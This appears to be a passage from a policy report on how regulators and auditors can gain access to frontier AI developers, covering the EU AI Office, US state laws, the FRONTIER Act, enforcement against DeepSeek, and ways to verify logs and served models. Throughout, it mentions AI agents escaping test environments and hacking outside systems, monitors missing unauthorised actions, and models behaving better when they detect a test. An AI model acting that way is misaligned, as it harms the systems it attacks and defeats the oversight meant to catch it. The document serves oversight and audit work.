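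This power is narrower than a licensing authority's. A licensing authority can wait until the developer proves its case, but the Commission has to learn about the model, identify an apparent breach and justify the urgency. If the invented developer announced a release for Friday and had submitted all its paperwork, the Commission would probably struggle to stop it in time. Still, the Commission has to give reasons that a court can review, so its power is more predictable than the pressure the White House applied to Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

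### What the Commission has done since August

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, and officials said on 31 July that they would consider whether to follow up formally. The AI Office sent its first information requests about four weeks later, on 29 August.

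Accounts of these requests differ. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The companies in the second set had not joined the technical talks on compliance that the European Commission had held with providers over the previous year. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. If it is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer questions about safety.

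In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office asked the two companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the article may be referring to those letters.

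As of mid-October the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92. It could have started one since then without announcing it, but Mondaq still described evaluations as something to expect. As far as the public knows, the EU's strongest access power is therefore untested. Nobody can yet say how long a developer would take to connect the Commission's testers, or how much of the regulation's list a court would uphold.

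It is also unclear when the Act begins to apply to a model. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico suggests that the official's broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

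The official's answer makes checking the invented developer's claim about its 1 million runs a circular problem. If all the runs used unreleased models, the Commission could apparently demand the logs that would show whether an agent escaped only if it already had evidence that one did. The Commission could avoid this problem if the developer used the same model in a product sold in Europe, or if an outside victim had already complained.

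Models that reached the market before August 2025 are another gap, because they have a transition period until August 2027. The Commission also has trouble enforcing against providers with no presence in the EU.

The AI Office may be short of staff too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but officials still have to choose the cases, write the decisions and defend them in court.

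Companies that build products on someone else's model can help the AI Office find cases. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that they have a right to complain if they think the model's provider has broken its duties. For example, a medical software company might notice that a model's safeguards have weakened, and the developer might refuse to explain why. Even if the company's contract contains no audit right, a well-documented complaint could give the Office grounds to ask for an explanation. A hospital that only uses the finished software doesn't have this particular right.

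### What state laws let an outsider inspect

American states regulate developers mainly by making them publish and report. The main state measures give an outsider quite different amounts to look at:

| Measure | Main provision | What an outsider may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | Published documents; officials also receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
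| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties from January 2027 | Published documents; officials also receive incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | An auditor examines the company for the public |
| California SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the state certify developers that apply | Whatever the developer opens to the certifier |
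| California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct | Nothing new |

Under California's SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and its own account of each incident, and no independent auditor has to check either. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state's attorney general a reason to investigate a doubtful claim, but investigators still need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get the evidence. Outsiders will be in much the same position under New York's law.

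Illinois is the exception because it requires an audit every year, even without an incident or a lawsuit. No audit is due before 2028, but the first auditor may want logs from 2027, and a developer that waits until the last moment to prepare may no longer have them.

The two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with weaknesses in the audit market, but neither would have helped an auditor whom a developer had turned away. Certification under SB 813 would have been voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined to apply. AB 1405 would have made it easier to find out who audits AI systems and to report misconduct by an auditor.

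### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Congress has a more ambitious proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act in July 2026. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires one kind of audit for large developers and a second, more demanding one for the very largest:

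| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
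| Auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary | The same, on request |
| Limits the developer may impose | On-site review, confidentiality, and bans on taking notes or copies | Reasonable protocols, narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information |
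| Reports | Once a year | At least every six months |

An auditor with this access could check nearly all the evidence for the 1 million runs. They could search the register, read the network logs, interview the night shift and probably test the monitor. They could not obtain the outside systems' own logs, because the bill gives auditors no power over those systems' owners.

What an audit finds depends heavily on the question the auditor has to answer. If the invented developer's framework promised that staff would review every alert within 24 hours, a compliance auditor could check whether they did. If the framework never mentioned alerts, the auditor might find the company fully compliant even though its monitor missed half of all unauthorised actions. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. A licensed verifier would avoid it, because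 it judges whether the monitoring is adequate and must include models the company uses only internally.

The bill would also remove some of the restrictions that outside reviewers accepted in 2026. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The report would have to describe any material limit on access. For compliance audits, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the full version, and justify its redactions.

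The draft is less clear about how much of a compliance audit the government would see. One provision sends the responsible Commerce official a redacted copy of the report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions. The sponsors should resolve this, since a regulator that gets only the redacted version would know little more than the public.

Developers would still choose and pay their auditors. A compliance auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. Accenture would find that hard to show, given its joint business with Anthropic. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) adds that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent.

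This bill would require verifiers to hold a licence but developers only to register. To develop or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a fee. The bill lists no power to reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous, so the requirement is a registration scheme rather than a licence. A developer that ignored it would owe $10,000 a day, and breaking the audit rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

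A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. According to Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This limit might have made it harder for the administration to act as it did in June, though officials could perhaps still have used export controls by citing a different reason.

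A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Either audit would do little to help a hospital worried about a model that gives poor medical advice to one patient at a time.

### Efforts to override the states

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to House committees on 23 July and was still pending there in September. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

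Even if a new Congress passed the bill in March 2027, large developers would have until March 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors. Verification would take longer to begin, because the Commerce Department would first have to write rules and license verifiers.

Much of the argument is about how a federal law would affect state laws. A June discussion draft included a three-year freeze on state rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said it was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois could therefore have lost its audits just as they were due to begin.

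Trahan's November revision would make the federal law a floor, overriding weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in force. It may be difficult to decide which law is more protective. A state might require two audits a year but let the developer limit what auditors see, while the federal law required one audit a year with full access. Full access would usually help auditors check a safety claim more than a second audit would.

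Some opponents still argue against the earlier version. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the bill. The July summary contains no such time limit. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at the same event that conflicting state rules burden companies, especially small ones. His concern is reasonable in general but weaker for frontier audits, which would apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion. The CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use.

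The administration has also tried to limit state laws without a federal statute. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's reply that the agency has no authority to override state law.

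Federal pressure can help stop a state bill even if the legal theory behind that pressure is doubtful. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

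Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place, though President Trump could veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but says their scope and timing are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster than Congress. Until a federal law passes or a court rules otherwise, developers should expect to comply with the state laws.

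### Supervision in place of a licence

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes an approach from banking that would give officials a more continuous role than any of these American laws does. A bank supervisor can read internal documents, interview employees and question a new product before it reaches customers. The supervisor then chooses how to respond to a problem, with options ranging from informal advice to a formal order.

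Supervision combines the power to gather information with the discretion to act on it. Wills argues that this suits AI because nobody can yet write detailed rules that will still make sense in a few years. Officials could start by reading reports and spreading good practices between companies, and intervene more forcefully if they found a serious risk. They would also learn about capable models that companies had not announced.

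A supervisor's discretion is useful in a case such as the 1 million runs. Suppose the supervisor finds that the developer's monitor misses half of the actions planted to test it, but that no agent has yet escaped. A prosecutor may have no case, but the supervisor could tell the company to fix the monitor within a month and run fewer unattended jobs until then. A company that expects a proportionate response also has more reason to admit the problem.

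Wills's proposal, though called supervision, resembles licensing. The law would forbid a company to carry out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. Officials could delay releases and, in extreme cases, revoke licences. The main difference from ordinary licensing is that the company would not have to prove each model safe before proceeding. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, says governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would achieve their aims, because supervision gives officials so much discretion.

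Wills acknowledges that this discretion may lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. The events of June 2026 make this a practical concern, since a supervisor under political direction could delay one company's model and approve its rival's. Publishing the reasons for decisions and giving companies quick access to a court would help, and both the EU procedure and the FRONTIER Act provide at least some of this protection.

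Supervisors may also become too deferential to the companies they oversee, particularly if those companies could later hire them at much higher salaries. Private evaluators face the same problem when they depend on a developer for their next invitation, but a developer can't replace its supervisor by inviting someone else.

Supervision needs people who can read training code and notice what a company has left out, and they are expensive because developers compete for them. The EU's answer is to hire outside experts for particular evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would let private verifiers do most of the work at the developers' expense. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, thinks this would build expertise quickly and give the government insight into how companies use their models internally. That seems plausible, but officials would still need to know enough to recognise a bad verifier.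 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recent cut in inspection hours also shows that a right of access is worth less without a budget to use it.

Giving more officials access to a developer's secrets also creates a security risk. Wills warns that supervisors could become targets for hackers. Supervisors could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the weights there, as private evaluators already do.

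The most serious objection is that supervision may come too late. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on 1 March, and a week later the AI Office asks for its test results and allows three weeks for a reply. By the time the reply is due, thousands of people may have copied the model. The Commission could order the developer to remove the model from its website, but nobody could recall the copies. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can restore a safeguard or switch the model off on the day it receives the order.

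Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release. Her framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have auditors verify that a model meets federal safeguards and would require developers to give them the access they need. If a model had to pass before release, the audit would be a licence in practice and would raise the same concerns about delay and favouritism. Congress could limit those concerns by requiring an advance audit only when a developer plans to publish the weights of a highly capable model. Developers that keep their weights private could release models without waiting, and supervisors could inspect those models afterwards.

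## Developers that refuse or cannot be reached

A legal right to inspect a model is of little use to an authority that can't make the developer comply. The authority's power to do so depends mostly on where the developer's money, staff and customers are.

| Developer | Orders with real force | How an authority enforces them | What may still be out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic developer that defies an order | Any valid order for records, testimony or tests | Court fines that grow daily, seizure of assets, jail for executives who disobey a judge | Logs the company has already deleted |
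| Foreign developer with local users | Limits on the local service; requests sent to a local representative | Fines on local assets; pressure on app stores and other local businesses | Records and staff abroad |
| Foreign developer with no local assets or users | Almost none | Help from the developer's own government | Nearly everything |
| Publisher of downloadable weights | Removal of the files; a demand for documentation | Orders to the publisher or the website that hosts the files | Copies that people have already made |

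### Which orders have force

If the invented developer ignored both a Federal Trade Commission demand for the register of its 1 million agent runs and the court order enforcing that demand, a judge could fine the company for each day it failed to comply. The judge could also jail an executive who was able to produce the register but refused.

A fine for refusing access has to be large enough to make the developer comply. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records from an investigation into North Korea's finances. A year of fines at that rate would total about $18 million, which a large AI developer could easily pay.

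One of those banks had no American branch, only an account with an American bank. The government could have ordered the American bank to close the account. Authorities often reach a foreign company this way, through a local business it needs. On 2 December 2026, for example, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep apps that create fake nude images off their services, according to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026).

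To create a local contact, Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

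But a representative holds documents and probably has no access to the developer's logs or weights. The Act's fines also apply to the provider, so a provider with no European assets could leave them unpaid. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

A developer with no assets or users in the country has little to lose by refusing. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that collects photographs from the internet, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. A regulator can ask a developer's home government for help, but that government may prefer to protect the company. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official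 approval.

### Italy and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, gave the company 20 days to answer questions. According to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, where it stored the data, and what it told users.

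DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

Garante Privacy's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), describes how officials tested this answer. The app had indeed gone from the stores, but the website still worked, and people who had registered earlier could still use the service. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under EU data protection law.

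On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It treated DeepSeek's failure to answer its main questions as a breach in itself, and the lack of an EU representative as another, so it could act without first finding out everything DeepSeek did with the data. It identified further breaches from DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which was available only in English and said the company stored data in China.

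The order doesn't seem to have closed the service. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months later, Italy's competition authority, a different body, recorded the chatbot answering questions in Italian. The authority's decision, AGCM (2025), cites this record and also shows that DeepSeek had begun to cooperate. The authority had opened a case in April because the company gave users too little warning that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek attended a hearing in September and offered commitments, which became binding on 16 December.

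DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian and a translation of its terms for visitors with Italian internet addresses. The company had no plans to enter Italy, yet the authority said this was the first time it had customised its site for any country. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it up to €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days if it breaks them repeatedly.

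An auditor would have gained little from the case. DeepSeek described in writing how it trained its models and promised to make them make up false information less often, but the decision sets no numerical target and cites no test of the improvements.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* compares the mixed results of other regulators. Greece ordered the company on 21 May 2025 to appoint an EU representative, and DeepSeek named a firm in Vienna a week later. A narrow order like this is easy to check and obey. But DeepSeek didn't comply with broader demands. Berlin's data protection commissioner had asked it on 6 May to stop sending data to China or withdraw its app, and by late June it had done neither. The commissioner then asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany, but neither blocked it. The study also questions part of Berlin's legal argument, which app stores are poorly placed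 to judge.

South Korea's privacy regulator had much more success with DeepSeek. It wrote to the company on 31 January, and the company admitted that it had neglected Korean law. DeepSeek suspended downloads in February, let users keep their prompts out of training from March, and stopped sending prompts to another Chinese company in April. It relaunched the app on 28 April, and the regulator planned inspections at least twice a year.

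The study suggests that DeepSeek valued the Korean market and feared a regulator that had once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. That is plausible, though DeepSeek was also a small company responding to a dozen governments at once.

Italy's ban was still in force in early 2026, according to the study. Diritto.it's *Garante Privacy 2025* reports that the regulator's latest annual report again highlights the decision, which apparently still stands. The ban never covered DeepSeek's downloadable weights. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to a US Center for AI Standards and Innovation figure cited in the study.

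### American inspectors and China's audit firms

The United States had more success with Chinese audit firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, wherever those firms are. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities denied it full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. They objected, among other things, that the audit files might contain state secrets, according to DLA Piper (2022).

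In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which put the audit firms' clients at risk of a trading ban. The Board must determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms (Justia, 2021). If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, identifies the listed companies that use those firms. After three such years in a row, the Commission had to ban those companies' shares from trading in the United States.

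The Board made this finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. Around 200 Chinese companies could have lost their American listings (Prentice, Yu and Heavey, 2022, *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access*). In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the Board, whose inspectors worked in Hong Kong from September to November. On 15 December the Board announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its finding. The withdrawal reset the three-year clock (Orrick, 2022, *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies*).

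PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the Act for China's agreement. The Board has an interest in praising a law that strengthened it, but the timing supports its claim. China signed less than nine months after the finding, following more than ten years of deadlock.

The Board has since used its access to punish bad audits, permanently barring a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*. But the agreement needs continual checking. In February 2026 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission said new members of the Board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026).

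Several conditions helped the Act succeed, and AI regulators have only some of them:

| Condition in the audit case | Position for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The firms had registered with an inspector that had clear powers | The EU's AI Office has comparable powers, but no American body does |
| The inspector could say whether its access was complete | Nobody has an accepted definition of complete access to a developer |
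| The clients badly wanted American investors | Some developers want foreign customers or investors; others can do without them |
| Stock exchanges could carry out the ban | App stores and cloud providers can block a service, but weights keep circulating |
| China's government could grant access and had a reason to | A government may consider its leading AI developer too important to expose |

Congress could supply some of the missing conditions for developers that want to sell shares to the American public, as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do. It could require listed developers to admit inspectors, with trading in their shares suspended after repeated refusals. This would have no effect on DeepSeek, which is privately owned. It would also hurt shareholders who had no part in the refusal, just as the 2020 Act threatened investors in companies whose accounts may have been sound.

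### Evidence that needs no permission

An auditor whom a developer turns away can still collect evidence elsewhere. Most of it concerns models that are already public.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the public product | How the product and its safeguards behave on the day | Whether the internal model is more capable or has weaker safeguards |
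| Tests of released weights | What the model can do after further training, and what happens inside it | How its successor behaves, or how the developer monitors its own agents |
| Cloud, chip and power records | How much computing the developer could have done, and when | What it trained, and how carefully |
| Company filings | Spending, lawsuits and risks, as the company describes them | Test results that the company left out |
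| Traces on other people's systems | That someone took a particular action at a particular time | Why a model did it, or whether others escaped unnoticed |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden models, ignored warnings, deleted records | Anything the employee did not see |

Simple tests of a public product can show that a developer's statement is false. The Garante opened DeepSeek's website and so disproved the company's claim that it did not operate in Italy. Released weights allow much deeper tests, because an auditor can remove the safeguards or inspect the model's internal activity without the developer knowing. However, test results from weights released last year are weak evidence about a model now in training.

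A developer's published documents can be misleading. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that Oregon blocked DeepSeek on state systems in February 2025, citing a privacy policy that said the service collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms". The company told Korean investigators that it had written the passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. Oregon was right to rely on the policy, but only an inspection could have shown what the app recorded.

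Power records can put a rough limit on how much computation a developer has used for training. A data centre that draws 50 megawatts can run about 36,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and averages 40% of that, the site can do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is just over the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act, so a regulator would have good reason to ask what the developer trained there, although the site might have spent those 90 days answering customers' questions instead.

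Records of chip sales and cloud bills can help establish who used computing equipment and when. A private auditor usually can't get these records, since cloud providers owe their customers confidentiality. A government can subpoena a provider within its jurisdiction even if the developer is abroad. A developer that owns its data centres in another country leaves much less evidence.

Company filings are in one way more reliable than a blog post, because a company that misleads investors about something important may break securities law. But lawyers write them cautiously, and a privately owned foreign developer may publish none.

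Traces on outside systems can reveal an unreleased model's behaviour without its developer's help, as when Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers. The owner of an attacked system should save the connection times, internet addresses and commands before they are routinely deleted. An investigator can then ask the cloud provider who was using an address at that time. The traces may still not identify the model, because human hackers and other companies' agents can use the same tools.

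### What employees can lawfully report

Only an insider is likely to know about a model that has left no trace outside the developer. Whether the law protects that person depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job at a large developer involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department who sees something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

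American federal law protects people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud. A separate statute lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect people who report AI security flaws or dangers that involve no breach of existing law.

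The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors as well as employees, and can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Private auditors fit poorly into these rules. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been in contact with METR, which is not a government authority and does not usually act as a lawyer. An auditor who hears from a worried employee should therefore suggest that they get legal advice before handing over any documents, and explain that a report to the attorney general may be safer. The auditor should then look for a second source, since one person may misremember or hold a grudge.

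These laws do little to protect staff in a country whose government treats the information as a state secret. China could prosecute an employee of a Chinese developer for sending safety records to a foreign regulator, and no European statute would prevent it.

### What a refusal proves

A refusal is some evidence that a developer has something to hide. How much depends on what other reasons it might have.

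In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have a monitor that misses half of all unauthorised actions. An auditor asks each developer for a complete copy of its monitoring code. Of the 20 with bad monitors, 16 refuse. Of the other 80, 32 refuse too, because they fear leaks. One in three of the 48 that refuse has a bad monitor, compared with one in five of the whole group.

Now suppose the auditor offers to run a short test on each developer's premises, take no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. The 16 developers with bad monitors still refuse, but only four of the others do, so four out of five refusers now have a bad monitor. These numbers are invented, but an auditor can make a real refusal more informative in the same way, by removing the innocent reasons for it. The auditor should record each offer and each reply.

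Courts call this kind of reasoning an adverse inference. They assume that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt its case. In American federal courts, if a company loses electronic records that it should have kept, a judge must find that it meant to deprive the other side of them before the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company.

An early order to keep records makes later gaps easier to interpret, because a company that deleted files after such an order would struggle to call the deletion routine. In January 2026, the European Commission told X to retain its documents on its chatbot Grok, according to CoinGeek's *Italy warns on AI deepfakes; UK critiques Grok for explicit images*.

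An auditor should also treat a refusal mainly as evidence about the claim that the refused test would have checked. If the invented developer refuses a test of its monitor, the auditor can reasonably doubt its claim that no unauthorised action went undetected. The refusal doesn't show that an agent attacked anyone, and it has almost no bearing on whether the model can help make a weapon.

Excluding a developer from a market can be fair without any such inference. In the 2020 Act, Congress decided that investors should not have to rely on audits that nobody could inspect. It did not accuse Chinese companies of fraud. A hospital can reject an unaudited model for the same reason, without proof that the model is dangerous.

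A government that bars a developer from a whole market takes the choice away from every customer there, so it should meet a higher standard. It should have published the duty to give access in advance, asked for no more than it needed, given the developer time to comply and allowed an appeal to a court. The risk should also be serious enough to justify what users lose. If the developer's own government forbids it to cooperate, a fine seems unfair because the company had no lawful way to comply. Exclusion may still be justified, since customers face the same unknown risk whoever is to blame.

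Governments also exclude developers for reasons that have little to do with audits. *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (Blasting News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems over national security concerns. China's commerce ministry said this broke an understanding between the two countries' presidents. A developer that expects a ban whatever it discloses has little reason to disclose anything, so an exclusion meant to obtain evidence should specify what the developer must provide to end it. South Korea did this, and DeepSeek's app returned on the day the company reported that it had complied.

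## Checking that what was handed over is genuine and complete

A developer that agrees to an audit can still mislead the auditor, sometimes without meaning to. It may provide a different model from the one its customers or engineers use, or the right model with safer settings than usual. It may hand over only some of its records. Even if everyone at the company is honest, the model may behave better when it detects a test.

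Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount an example involving Meta's public library, where regulators can search for adverts. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to find scam adverts, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts they turned up in Japan. The regulators' search results were real, but they were poor evidence about the adverts nobody had searched for.

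### Comparing the audited model with the one in use

The auditor can start with the file that holds the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. If the auditor calculates the hash on the audit machine and on the machines that serve customers, and the two match, the files are the same. But the settings may still differ, so the auditor should also compare how the two behave:

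1. Write several hundred prompts that resemble ordinary use, and keep them secret.
2. Send them to the audit copy and, in the same week, to the public product, using customer accounts that the developer can't connect with the auditor.
3. Collect several replies to each prompt and compare the two sets statistically.
4. Ask the developer to explain any difference, and repeat the comparison after each update.

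A word-for-word comparison won't work, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Even without that randomness, chips can get slightly different results by adding the same numbers in a different order, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting held by two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test for models with public weights. The auditor ranks the service's reply among replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so an uneven spread of ranks over many prompts suggests a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might use a substitute for only some requests, or recognise the auditor's prompts and answer them with the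 right model. Ordinary-looking prompts and a larger sample help with both problems.

An auditor with access to the weights can use stronger tests. In *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a compact summary of the model's internal activity with each reply, and the auditor recalculates it. The method made no errors in its developers' tests with altered models, prompts and numerical precision. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related method. MATS, a research training programme, reports that, given one output from the right model and one from a version compressed to 4-bit weights, this method can tell which is which more than 99.9% of the time from two tokens (words or parts of words).

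The invented developer's 1 million agent runs were internal, so there is no public product to compare against. The auditor can instead replay part of a logged run. They give everything recorded before, for example, step 12, including the results returned by tools, to the model named in the register. They then check whether that model would plausibly have written step 12 as logged. If the step is extremely improbable, someone may have edited the log or recorded the wrong model or settings.

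### Finding the runs that have no log

Replaying a log can't reveal runs that left no log. Suppose 1% of the 1 million runs, or 10,000, have none. The chance that n runs picked at random all have logs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% when n is 299. A random sample of 299 runs therefore gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one without a log.

| Runs without a log | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
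|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 299 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

If all 299 sampled runs have logs, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of runs lack one. That is useful, but it doesn't confirm the developer's claim, which a single unnoticed break-in would refute.

The calculation also fails if the auditor picks from an incomplete list. Suppose the developer supplies a register of the 990,000 runs that have logs and leaves out the 10,000 that don't. Every run on the register has a log, so the auditor will find no gap, whether they check 299 runs or all 990,000.

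The auditor therefore needs a second list from someone other than the developer. If the agents ran on rented machines, the cloud provider's usage records are a good choice. The auditor would:

1. Get the records directly from the cloud provider, with the developer's permission or under a legal order.
2. Match every entry to the register by machine and time, using software.
3. List the activity that appears in the provider's records but not in the register, which may be omitted runs.
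4. List the runs that appear only in the register, which may have the wrong date or may never have happened.
5. Ask the developer to explain both lists, and check the explanations against a third source, such as network logs.

Software can compare the complete lists, so the auditor needs to sample only for work that takes human time, such as reading logs. If the provider's records cover 8,000 of the 10,000 omitted runs, the comparison can reveal all 8,000. The other 2,000 remain hidden unless they left traces elsewhere. METR's random sample of messages exposed a similar gap in the transcripts that OpenAI first provided after the Hugging Face attack.

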